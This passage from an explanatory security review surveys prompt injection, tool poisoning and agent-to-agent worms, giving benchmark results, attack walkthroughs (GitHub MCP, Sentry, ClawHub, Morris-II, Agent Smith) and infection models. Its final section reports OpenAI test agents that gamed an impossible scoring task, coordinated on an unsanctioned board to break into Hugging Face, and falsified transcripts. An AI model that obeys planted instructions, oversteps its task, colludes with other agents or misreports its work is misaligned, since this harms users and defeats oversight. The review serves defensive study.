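Every model faced the same 45 scenarios, which came from published techniques. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that a model may do well partly because its training included similar attacks. Each run also had only one user request, while real agents often work through long sessions in which hostile text can stay in the context or return from memory. They measured only attempts to access data, so the results don't cover an agent that deletes files or makes a payment it shouldn't.

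Tests with adaptive attackers, who change an attack after seeing how the model responds, address the first of these limits. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) has the most detailed published results for recent models. Anthropic was testing its own products, and the results cover instructions hidden in what tools return, not in tool descriptions. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded when the models ran with extended thinking and without Anthropic's additional safeguards.

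| Model | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Opus 4.8 fell for 1.5% of the known attacks in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, but for 31.5% of the attempts in the browser. Mythos 5 fell for 29.7% in the browser, and it is the same underlying model as Fable 5, the most resistant model in that study. The comparison isn't controlled, because professional attackers wrote the browser attacks and Anthropic chose the 129 test environments so that the model would always see the hostile text. Still, a model that almost never falls for published attacks can fall far more often for those of a determined attacker in another setting.

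The table also shows no consistent effect from capability or reasoning. Sonnet 5, a less capable model than Mythos 5, did far better in the browser but about the same in coding. Turning off extended thinking lowered Opus 4.8's rate in the browser from 31.5% to 17.8% but raised its rate in coding from 7.03% to 17.44%.

An attacker who can keep trying can succeed even if few attempts work. In the coding test, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 worked, but at least one worked in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they target, and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch.

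Anthropic reports no successful browser attacks on Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5 with its strongest safeguards switched on. Those safeguards are separate programs that inspect tool results and proposed actions, so the result is little evidence of how well the models resist attacks on their own.

The same document compares different companies' models on a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers. The benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks that had worked across several models in a public competition. The most relevant result is the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

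| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

Anthropic published this comparison and has a stake in the result, although the attacks came from outside the company. The ranking is consistent with Shaikh and Montaruli's independent finding that GPT-5.5 was more vulnerable than Anthropic's newer models.

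Other developers' documents are harder to use. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection with a single robustness score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. Models also change faster than the tests, so the rates above already describe older models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successors to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 9 November, less than four months after the Opus 5 results.

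### Can training ever bring the rate to zero?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that an agent working on its own will always face a trade-off between obeying attackers and refusing legitimate requests. Their argument applies *contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, to an agent's actions. The theory holds that whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its context, including who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns and under what authority it is shared.

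An email might ask an agent to pay a travel refund and say that the head of department has approved it. Nothing about the wording is suspicious, but the agent should pay only if the approval is real. An agent that ignores all claims in emails will be safe from this fraud but will also refuse genuine refunds.

The formal version is short. Suppose there are two possible situations, one in which the action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has created the same appearance. The agent's observation, which includes everything it has been able to verify, is identical in both. Let *p* be the probability that the agent acts when it sees this observation. Since it can't tell the situations apart, *p* is the same in each. The chance that it carries out the attack is then *p*, and the chance that it blocks the legitimate action is 1 − *p*. The two always add up to 1:

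*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

At least one of the error rates must therefore be 50% or more. For example, an agent that pays 30% of the time pays 30% of the fraudulent refunds and refuses 70% of the genuine ones. An agent that always makes the same choice gets one of the two situations wrong every time. More training can change *p*, but it can't reduce the sum of the two error rates.

The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions. It assumes that two such situations exist, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state they haven't proved for every deployment. Whether they exist depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker controls. The proof also assumes that there is a settled answer to which actions are appropriate. It considers one pair of situations at a time, so it sets no lower limit on the overall share of attacks that succeed. An agent could make very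 few errors of either kind in a job where ambiguous requests are rare.

In the calculator attack, the tool's description told the agent to hand over the user's SSH keys. An honest calculator would almost never need those keys, so the agent can refuse every time and rarely block a legitimate request, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Many of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios, which involve stealing a planted secret, are of this kind, and that is probably one reason some models could get close to zero. The invoice agent is a harder case because a fraud check might really need to see a supplier's recent invoices, and the agent has only the tool's description to go on. Unless the company can check the description some other way, the agent can't distinguish the honest update from the malicious one.

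Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how easily an attacker can produce such lookalikes. They targeted an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had requested only a reading task, such as summarising emails, and had not authorised any reply. Emails claiming that the assistant had permission to reply made it do so in 0.67% of cases. When a second copy of Sonnet 4.6 wrote the emails and revised them over repeated attempts, the rate rose to 96.7%. Most of the successful emails made a false authorisation look like the user's own words. The set-up favoured the attacker in one respect, because the assistant had been instructed to send replies directly when appropriate, without asking the user first.

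Training against familiar attacks didn't help with this problem. The researchers compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version of it that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. Without the user's authorisation, the original model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission, and SecAlign replied to 88.2%. SecAlign also replied to more of the neutral emails in the same test (85.1% against 49.8%). It therefore misjudged what the user had asked it to do even when an email made no false claim of permission.

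More information helps, as the theorem would predict, because it can make the two situations look different. In a separate experiment without an attacker, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a request that went beyond what the user had delegated. Sonnet 4.6 carried it out in 29.9% of cases when it had no history with the sender, and in 7.0% when it had already handled some legitimate requests. GPT-5.4's rate fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. In another experiment, one email thread combined an authorised request with an unauthorised one. GPT-5.2 carried out the unauthorised part in 65% of cases, and in 12% once the user had stated explicitly that outside messages needed approval. For GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, the same statement reduced the rate to zero.

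Cryptographic proof of who sent a message or a check against company records would also tell some of the situations apart. Each such method covers only some of the claims an attacker could make. The agent can ask the user about the rest, but then it is no longer working on its own, and its safety depends on how carefully the user reads the question.

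## How does corruption pass from one agent to another, and what limits its spread?

Corruption passes between agents through the material they exchange in ordinary work, such as messages, shared memory and files, and the context and permissions an agent hands to its sub-agents. In laboratory experiments, researchers have spread hostile text through whole groups of agents. The spread slows or stops when agents fail to pick up the text, copy it badly, or lose it quickly enough compared with how fast they pass it on. Each agent's permissions limit the damage it can do.

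### Messages between agents

Paul and Nandy built a system of six agents that analyses company filings in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026). An orchestrator divides up the work, and the other agents handle retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. In their example, the compliance agent reads a tool result that contains a hidden instruction to approve all requests. The agent then sends an approval to the orchestrator, which passes it on without checking it again. A filter on material entering the system never inspects that approval, because the message originates inside the system.

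The study tested 14 kinds of attack, with 50 versions of each, on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B). Attacks made an agent act outside its role in 31% of attempts when they came through messages between agents, 43% when they came through tool outputs and 19% when they came through the user's input. These rates are on the high side because the study gives the result for the most vulnerable of the three models on each kind of attack. The newest models resist poisoned tools far better than older ones, but we can't tell from these figures whether they also resist messages from other agents.

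An agent will probably follow a message from another agent in its system more readily than a command on a web page. A sub-agent's job is to do what the orchestrator asks, and the orchestrator expects the sub-agent's answer because it requested it. A command looks out of place in a weather forecast but normal in a message from the orchestrator, so training a model to disregard instructions in tool results may do little to protect it from other agents. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) cites a study by Lupinacci and colleagues that reported 100% compliance with malicious requests from peer agents, even by models that resisted the same requests when injected directly. If that holds for current models, tests of single agents underestimate the risk in a group.

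The first detailed study of this channel was *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024). In its attack, hostile text in a web page, PDF or email directs the first agent to drop its task and copy the whole text into its output, so that the next agent receives it too. The text can also give different jobs to agents with different tools. In the data theft scenario, one agent reads the document, a second adds records from a database, and a third writes code that sends the records out, so no single agent needs both access to the database and a way to send data out.

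Lee and Tiwari tested chains of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 120 user requests. In some runs every agent saw the full message history, and in others each saw only part of what earlier agents had written. The attack succeeded about 20% less often with partial histories, because every agent then had to copy the malicious text for it to reach the end of the chain. For example, if each of five agents copies the text 90% of the time, all five copy it only 59% of the time. With a full history, a later agent can still read the text even if an earlier one ignored it.

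With partial histories, hostile text that did not copy itself rarely compromised more than two agents. In the data theft scenario with full histories and more than three agents, however, it did better than self-copying text by an average of 8.48%, probably because copying gives each agent more to get right.

Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on the less capable GPT-3.5. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had ignored the hostile text in 66% of cases and GPT-3.5 in only 9%. GPT-3.5 tended instead to garble the text or fail to act on it. A model that copies text accurately spreads an attack more effectively unless its training also makes it refuse.

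Lee and Tiwari found that labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced the attacks' success rate by only 5%. Labelling combined with an instruction never to modify the user's instructions brought the rate down to 3%. They wrote their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones may get past such defences.

When Paul and Nandy added cryptographic signatures and a record of each message's origin, the success rate of attacks between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. They argue that an injected instruction can't forge a signature. Signatures would stop a message that impersonates another sender, but a compromised agent can presumably sign its own output, so the size of the drop may depend on how the test delivered its attacks.

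### Shared memory and files

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) demonstrates how corruption can spread between email assistants through stored messages. The attack, named Morris-II after the 1988 internet worm, relies on *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). In RAG, software searches a database for documents related to the current task and adds them to the model's prompt.

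The attacker sends one email, and the recipient's assistant stores it in its database. When the recipient later asks for help with another email, the assistant may retrieve the hostile one as background. The model then copies the hostile text into the new draft, together with private details from other emails. Once the user sends the draft, the next person's assistant stores it, and the cycle can repeat. The attacker does nothing after the first email and doesn't receive the private details, which go to the people the victims are writing to.

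Cohen and colleagues built their own assistant on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and gave it the mailboxes of 20 employees, with 100 emails each, from the Enron dataset, a public archive of company email. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails as background for replying or expanding a draft, about 20% of the time it retrieved the hostile email, copied it in full and leaked something private. At that rate, the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails.

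Retrieval was a major obstacle. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, one version of the hostile email came up 77.1% of the time and another only 19.5%, depending on how closely the opening paragraph matched the subject at hand. Copying errors mattered less at first. In a separate test, the researchers assumed that retrieval always worked and passed the text through 20 assistants in a row. Complete copies with private data survived more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh assistant. By the twentieth, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails were in the prompt. The test counted only exact copies, so including altered text that still worked would raise these figures.

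*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the version published at the CCS security conference, renamed the attack RAGworm and reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one in five, that would take about a hundred emails to different people, so the speed depends heavily on how much mail users send through their assistants.

The researchers called the attack "zero-click". According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this means only that the recipient needn't open an attachment or follow a link; the assistant must still store, retrieve and process the email automatically. The paper also notes that the researchers showed the attack was feasible but did not observe a worm in public email systems.

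Later research has also been done in the laboratory. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) deals with spread across different agent platforms. The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) uses a language model to devise an attack on each new computer, so it doesn't depend on other agents obeying its text.

Shared files can mislead an agent even when they contain no instructions. In one of Cai and colleagues' tests, a main agent checked that a shared file was safe and recorded the result. A compromised sub-agent meanwhile changed the file. The framework did not alert the main agent to the change, and the file was still recorded as safe. Any agent that relied on that record would have been relying on a check of the old contents.

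### Sub-agents that inherit context and permissions

When an agent creates a sub-agent, the framework decides what the new agent starts with. Cai and colleagues studied OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent that can give a sub-agent its parent's chat history, tool settings and login credentials. If the parent's context contains hostile text, the sub-agent starts with a copy of it, so the text spreads without anyone having to persuade the sub-agent to accept it.

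They demonstrated this with a harmless rule. They told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a user typed "popcorn", then had it create a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. When a user typed "popcorn" to the sub-agent, it read out the file, including text added after the sub-agent was created. A hostile rule could have been passed on in the same way.

The sub-agent also had far more tools than it needed. By default, OpenClaw gives a sub-agent every tool except those that manage sessions. The researchers had turned on command-line access, and a sub-agent with an unrelated assignment ran a disguised program and set it to start whenever the user logged in. In another test, a sub-agent that reported Bitcoin prices shut down another sub-agent when told to, although only their parent agent should have been able to do that. An attacker could use this to stop an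 agent that checks the others' work.

Models from five other developers, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2, showed the same behaviours. The study shows that the framework allows these failures, but it doesn't report how often each test succeeded.

Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, reduce the risk by starting each sub-agent with a prompt written for its role. Hostile text reaches the sub-agent only if it is in the part the parent passes on. Neither framework enforces a list of permitted tools for each role. Cai and colleagues attribute the lower risk to the frameworks having fewer features, not to deliberate security design, so a later feature could undo it.

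One proposal is for the framework to fix each sub-agent's tools according to its role when the sub-agent is created, and to check every tool call outside the model. A parent could not grant a permission it lacked. Paul and Nandy tested a similar restriction, which blocked every attempt in their tests to use a tool outside an agent's role. It also reduced the success rate of attacks on the orchestrator's coordination from 28% to 16%, but attacks through messages still succeeded 31% of the time. The restriction limits which tools a compromised agent can use, but it doesn't stop the agent from misleading other agents that may have the permissions it lacks.

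### Remote agents reached over A2A

An agent called over A2A, the protocol for delegating work between organisations, normally runs with its own tools, memory and permissions, so it doesn't inherit the caller's context, which an OpenClaw sub-agent can do. Corruption can still spread through the task the caller sends, the messages the two agents exchange and the artifact the called agent returns.

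The caller can't see what the remote agent has read, so it has to judge the artifact by its contents. A company that finds hostile text in its own agents can't clean the memory of a supplier's agent, which may send the text back later. None of the three founding studies, all from 2024, tested A2A, which did not exist yet.

### Agent Smith and the condition for containment

The third founding study, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), examined how fast an infection could spread through a very large population of agents. It used an image instead of text. Pixel changes too slight for a person to notice made agents retrieve the image and produce a harmful response chosen in advance. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads images and text.

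In each round, the simulation paired the agents at random, with one asking a question and the other answering. The questioner picked an image from its album and sent it to the answerer, which saved it. In each chat, the hostile image could therefore spread only from the questioner to the answerer. Each album held a fixed number of images and dropped the oldest when full, so an agent could lose the hostile image and later receive it again.

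One hostile image infected almost all of 256 agents by round 24. In a simulation of one million agents, the infected share approached 100% after 27 to 31 rounds. The paper's summary describes infection starting from a single agent, but the researchers started the million-agent run with the image in 1,024 albums to reduce computation.

The paper models the spread with an equation. Let *p* be the infected share of agents. The transmission rate *β* is the chance that an infected questioner infects a clean answerer, and the recovery rate *γ* is the chance that an infected agent loses the image in a given round. Then

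d*p*/d*t* = *βp*(1 − *p*)/2 − *γp*

The first term counts new infections. The probability that a chat pairs an infected questioner with a clean answerer is *p*(1 − *p*), and a fraction *β* of those chats transmit the image. The term is divided by two because each round has half as many chats as agents. The second term counts recoveries.

(Strictly, the paper's equation is for the share of agents that carry the image, some of which may not behave harmfully. The two shares are equal if every carrier does.)

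When *β* is greater than 2*γ*, the infected share settles at *p* = 1 − 2*γ*/*β*, where new infections equal recoveries. Otherwise the infection dies out. Recovery needs to be only half as fast as transmission to end the infection, because an infected agent can pass the image on only in the rounds when it asks the question.

Suppose *β* is 0.8 and *γ* is 0.2. The infection settles at 1 − 0.4/0.8, or half the agents. Starting from one agent in a thousand, it takes about 31 rounds to reach a quarter of them. If *γ* rises to 0.4, *β* equals 2*γ* and the infection dies out, but it takes 245 rounds to fall from half the agents to 1%. With *γ* at 0.5, the same decline takes about 29 rounds. A defence that only just meets the condition would therefore leave many agents infected for a long time.

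According to the equation, starting the million-agent run from one agent instead of with a head start would have added about 14 rounds, even with perfect transmission and no recovery. The delay is modest because early growth is exponential.

Shorter memories slowed the spread in the experiments, as the equation predicts. With one version of the image, 89% of agents were misbehaving in round 16 when albums held ten images, and 56% when they held two. The infection still reached 90%, about six rounds later. Gu and colleagues leave open how to build a practical defence that meets the condition.

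Lee and Tiwari saw hostile text both spread and die out in a simulated town of GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a model had rated them. Hostile text that manipulated its own importance rating spread from one agent to all 50 in about 11 turns. Without the manipulation, the text received a low rating, and the infection died out after three turns because agents stopped recalling it.

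### Where a company's agents differ from the model

Random pairing is the least realistic assumption. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes hierarchies, pipelines and networks whose connections change with the task, and notes that this structure affects how compromise spreads. An average transmission rate hides the difference between an infection at the last step of a pipeline, which may spread no further, and an infected orchestrator, which can reach every agent in the system.

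The equation also treats *β* and *γ* as constants, but in Cohen and colleagues' tests, transmission depended on the email's subject and fell after many copies. Agents also run on different models. Gu and colleagues infected nearly all of a population split evenly between two models, but they had designed the image to work on both. An attacker who doesn't know which models a company uses would probably do worse.

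Recovery also differs, because the simulated agents forgot the image at a steady rate, whereas a company's agents may keep a document for years and then all lose it at once when someone finds and deletes it. New sub-agents can also start out infected, which the equation doesn't account for.

Chance matters more in small systems, and the equation describes averages over a large population, while a company might connect only six agents. In a system that small, one refusal could end an infection even if *β* is well above 2*γ*, and one success could spread it to every agent. The infected share is also a poor measure of harm, since one compromised agent with access to payments may do more damage than five that only summarise documents. The condition for containment is most useful for deciding what a defence should change, and a company can't use it to estimate its own risk.

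Experiments confirm that the arrangement of agents matters, though they don't test infection directly. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to a single agent and to groups of agents, and recorded how often each completed the task. The attacker was the user. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, with four specialist agents in each group.

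| Arrangement | Browser tasks | Code generation | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| An orchestrator directs the specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Each agent passes its work to the next | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| All agents can talk to one another | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Groups were usually more vulnerable, but no arrangement was safest in every test. Hagag and colleagues think the main cause is that splitting up a task hides its purpose. A specialist agent told to click a button or fill in a field has little reason to refuse. In the browser tests, agents that could all talk to one another also saw the whole task, and they refused more often. The desktop tests used only 44 harmful tasks, so the differences between arrangements there amount to a few tasks each.

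The underlying model mattered at least as much. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. Sharing all memory between agents gave a consistent improvement in only one of six comparisons. Shared memory lets agents notice a harmful pattern, but it also gives them more of what they need to carry out the task.

The study excluded indirect prompt injection, poisoned memory and hostile agents inside the system, so its percentages don't measure how often corruption spreads between agents. The explanation about split tasks should still apply to a compromised orchestrator, which could divide a harmful job into requests that each look routine to the agent that receives them.

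### Attacking agents and infected agents

*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two kinds of compromised agent. The attacker manipulates an *attacking agent* directly, for example through its prompt, memory or tools. An *infected agent* gives sound answers at first, but begins to produce the attacker's result after hearing from other agents. It may have no hostile tool or altered prompt, so inspecting its configuration could reveal nothing wrong.

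In one test, groups of agents discussed a problem over several rounds, with attacking agents active at the start. When the defence dealt with the attacking agents but not the agents they had infected, the attack success rate after three rounds was higher than when it dealt with both, by 11% for attacks on memory and 30% for attacks through tools. The rate also kept rising between the first round and the third, so the infected agents were still misleading others. Zhou and colleagues built a detector, INFA-Guard, around the distinction between attacking and infected agents.

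Gu and colleagues' equation also shows this. When *β* is greater than 2*γ*, the infection settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β* whatever share of agents it started from. Removing the first agent after it has infected others temporarily lowers the infected share, but it doesn't change *β* or *γ*, so the infection returns to the same level. Removal alone works only if it happens before the first transmission or if the infection was already going to die out. In the email attack, the original sender could close the account after one message without affecting the spread.

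Cleaning up therefore means finding every copy of the hostile text, including those in shared memory and in running sub-agents. In OpenClaw, removing the text from a parent agent leaves it in any sub-agent that copied the parent's context earlier. Cai and colleagues propose a shared log of withdrawn material, which each sub-agent would check before acting on what it inherited. They suggest that the framework's code could enforce this check, because a model told to consult the log might not respond to it reliably.

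## Which of these attacks have occurred in deployed systems?

Researchers have hijacked agents in widely used products, and attackers have released malicious tools, skills and instruction files. Confirmed harm to identified users is much harder to find in the public record. Some of the best-known cases are not tool poisoning, because the attacker used ordinary malicious code and did not need to mislead a model.

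In a demonstration, researchers usually play both the attacker and the victim, so it shows only that an attack can work. A malicious component in circulation is evidence that someone tried to attack real users. Confirming harm requires evidence that a particular user lost something. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a separate kind of case because no outside attacker was involved.

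### Demonstrations on live products

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes an attack through GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent work with a user's code repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers created a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones, and filed an issue containing hostile instructions. They then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues.

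The agent read the hostile issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public repository. The leak included the account holder's salary, a plan to move to South America and the name of a private project. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow every call and stop watching.

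The attack affected no real users. The company found the weakness with its own automated scanner, which looks for sequences of tool calls that could carry private data to an outsider. The company sells products that address this problem, but it published the full record of the agent's actions, so readers can check what happened.

Invariant Labs distinguishes the attack from tool poisoning because GitHub's tools had not been compromised. But the malicious text reached the model in a tool's result, so the attack is tool poisoning under the broader definition that includes results. The company argues that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing its server, because the server did what the agent requested.

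In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its MCP server would inspect tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. That check could stop a planted issue from extracting a password, but it probably would not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

A demonstration from June 2026 went further by reaching agents that belonged to real companies. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes how the security company Tenet planted fake error reports in Sentry, which collects reports of software faults. Each contained a command presented as Sentry's advice on fixing the fault. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix the unresolved errors, the agent read the report through MCP and ran the command. Tenet reported an 85% success rate and said the attack worked on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

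According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code during a validation period that ended on 17 June. Although this was a test and not a criminal attack, it is stronger evidence than a test on the researchers' own accounts because it indicates that agents in ordinary use will act on a poisoned result from a trusted tool.

### Malicious code in tool packages

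In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Someone had copied the code of a server made by Postmark, a company that delivers email for other companies' software, and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. In version 1.0.16, that person added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to their own address.

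Koi's software flagged the package because its behaviour changed in that version. The company contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package from npm, which did not remove the copies people had already installed. Postmark said that it had no involvement and that its own services were unaffected. It advised anyone who had used the fake package to check their email logs. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, dates from 26 September.

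Both companies emphasise that the attacker built trust over fifteen harmless versions, but there were only about two days in which to do so. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. The package had 1,643 downloads in total, some of which may have been of the harmless versions.

This attack used ordinary malicious code, not tool poisoning. The agent chose the right tool and supplied the right recipient, and the server's code then added another. A model's ability to resist planted instructions would not have protected the emails. The attack fits the definition of a rug pull because the tool became malicious after users had installed it, but the attacker changed the tool's code rather than its description. The extra recipient would appear in the email logs but probably not in the agent's record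 of its tool calls.

A larger case followed in February 2026 on ClawHub, a marketplace where users of the personal agent OpenClaw find *skills*, which are add-ons containing instructions and code. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on the site and judged 341 to be malicious. Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the company, began the audit with an OpenClaw agent he used for research to check what the agent had been installing, rather than in response to a victim's complaint or a security alert.

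Of the 341 skills, 335 appeared to belong to one campaign. They were disguised as useful add-ons, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers, and their documentation included instructions to install another program first, which was malware. The version for Apple computers stole saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Of the other six skills, two had a backdoor hidden in working code, three used a fake authentication program, and one was disguised as a weather tool but sent the agent's stored credentials to the attacker.

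Most of these skills tricked people into installing conventional malware. The distinction is less clear than in the Postmark case, because an agent may also read a skill's documentation. If an agent carried out the installation step, the text describing that step would work as a planted instruction. Koi describes users following the steps but doesn't report how often agents did.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen from 11.9% to less than 8% because the marketplace grew even faster. Unit 42, the research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that Trend Micro separately confirmed that skills on the site were distributing the same malware for Apple computers. Unit 42 also notes that an installed skill can act with all of the agent's authority. There is therefore good evidence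 that the campaign existed, but Koi did not count victims because it examined the skills, not the computers of people who installed them.

### Poisoned tools in circulation

Two other campaigns in 2026 did use text to mislead models. The first, which the security company Socket reported in February, combined tool poisoning with ordinary malware. It used 19 npm packages that imitated popular developer tools. According to SecurityWeek, the malicious code installed a rogue MCP server for Claude Code, Cursor and other coding agents, and relied on prompt injection to extract data. SC Media reports that this was the second stage of the attack, intended to make agents send out credentials without the user noticing. The attacker's code was therefore running on the victim's computer before any model read the hostile text. The packages are no longer in the npm registry.

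The second campaign is the closest match to the attack that Invariant Labs first disclosed in April 2025. On 12 August 2026, *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) reported that someone was distributing a malicious MCP server by proposing changes to public GitHub projects. Fogel works at Pillar Security, another company that sells protection for AI systems. The server offered to format and summarise text, and at first it looked harmless. After a connected client had made three tool calls, the server changed the text it supplied to the agent, directing it to look for login keys, cloud credentials and other sensitive files.

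This is both tool poisoning in the strict sense and a rug pull. It shows that attackers have tried the technique outside the laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they succeed, which depends heavily on the model.

### A planted instruction file

Coding agents often read standing instructions from a file in the folder where they start. Developers use this file, commonly named `AGENTS.md`, to tell an agent how to work on a project. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, reports a hostile `AGENTS.md` file in a customer's Downloads folder.

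An alert showed that the company's software had stopped a coding agent from installing an npm package already known to be malicious. Staff then traced the request to the file, which was written to look like engineering notes. The software blocked the installation before any code ran, so the case involves one machine and no known loss.

Nobody knew how the file had got there. Forever Security argues that a website could have delivered it, because a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. To test this, the company built such a page and, in an isolated system, used the file from the customer's machine to reproduce the attack on Codex. It also reproduced the attack on Claude Code.

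The tests make it plausible that a website delivered the file, but they don't establish that this happened to this customer. The article's subtitle nevertheless states that attackers are dropping instructions into Downloads folders from the web. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, more carefully notes that the company could not determine where the file came from. The evidence supports one real attempt in which an agent began to follow a planted file. We don't know whether it was part of a wider campaign against Downloads folders.

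The file is an indirect prompt injection but not tool poisoning, because the text was not in a tool's description or result. It also had an advantage over a poisoned tool, because agents are supposed to follow instructions in an `AGENTS.md` file but not in a tool result. Forever Security concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because their agents behaved as designed. That seems too strong, since a harness could ask the user before trusting an instruction file in a folder that websites can write to.

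### Confirmed harm to users

No one has confirmed a loss by an identified user in any of the four best-known cases (GitHub, Postmark, ClawHub and the planted file). The GitHub researchers attacked their own account, and Forever Security's software stopped the agent in time.

The fake Postmark server comes closest to an attack with confirmed victims. Its malicious version copied every email sent through it and didn't depend on a model making a mistake, so anyone who used that version to send email almost certainly lost data. But neither Koi nor Postmark named a victim or reported how many emails reached the attacker. ClawHub probably had victims too, given how many malicious skills it hosted and what the malware could steal. The evidence there is weaker because a skill could be listed in the marketplace without anyone installing it.

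Both of these likely cases of harm involve malicious code. The public evidence that tool poisoning works on deployed agents comes mainly from demonstrations. The closest thing to a field trial is Tenet's test code at more than 100 companies.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour started among the agents and spread between them, without an outsider planting a tool or a message.

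OpenAI later invited three outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

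Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they began looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers, and the attack grew out of a joint effort to deceive it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal answers. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but still joined it.

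More than 50 agents were using the board within a few hours of the first message. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed its assignments on, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then using the board were taking part in the attack.

This resembles agent-to-agent corruption in one respect, because messages from some agents led others to act against the interests of the company running them. But in the Agent Smith simulation, a hostile image corrupted agents that had no reason to misbehave, whereas many of OpenAI's agents were already trying to cheat before they found the board. The messages may have changed those agents' goals, or only shown them how to achieve the goals they already had.

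Seven hundred is 58% of the 1,200 agents that used the board. The investigators studied only those agents, and tens of thousands of others were running, so the counts don't give an infection rate for all the agents running.

The evidence is unusually detailed. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. However, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, and a small part of the agents' communication was missing. There was also so much material that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The exact figures are therefore estimates, but these problems cast little doubt on the scale of the event.

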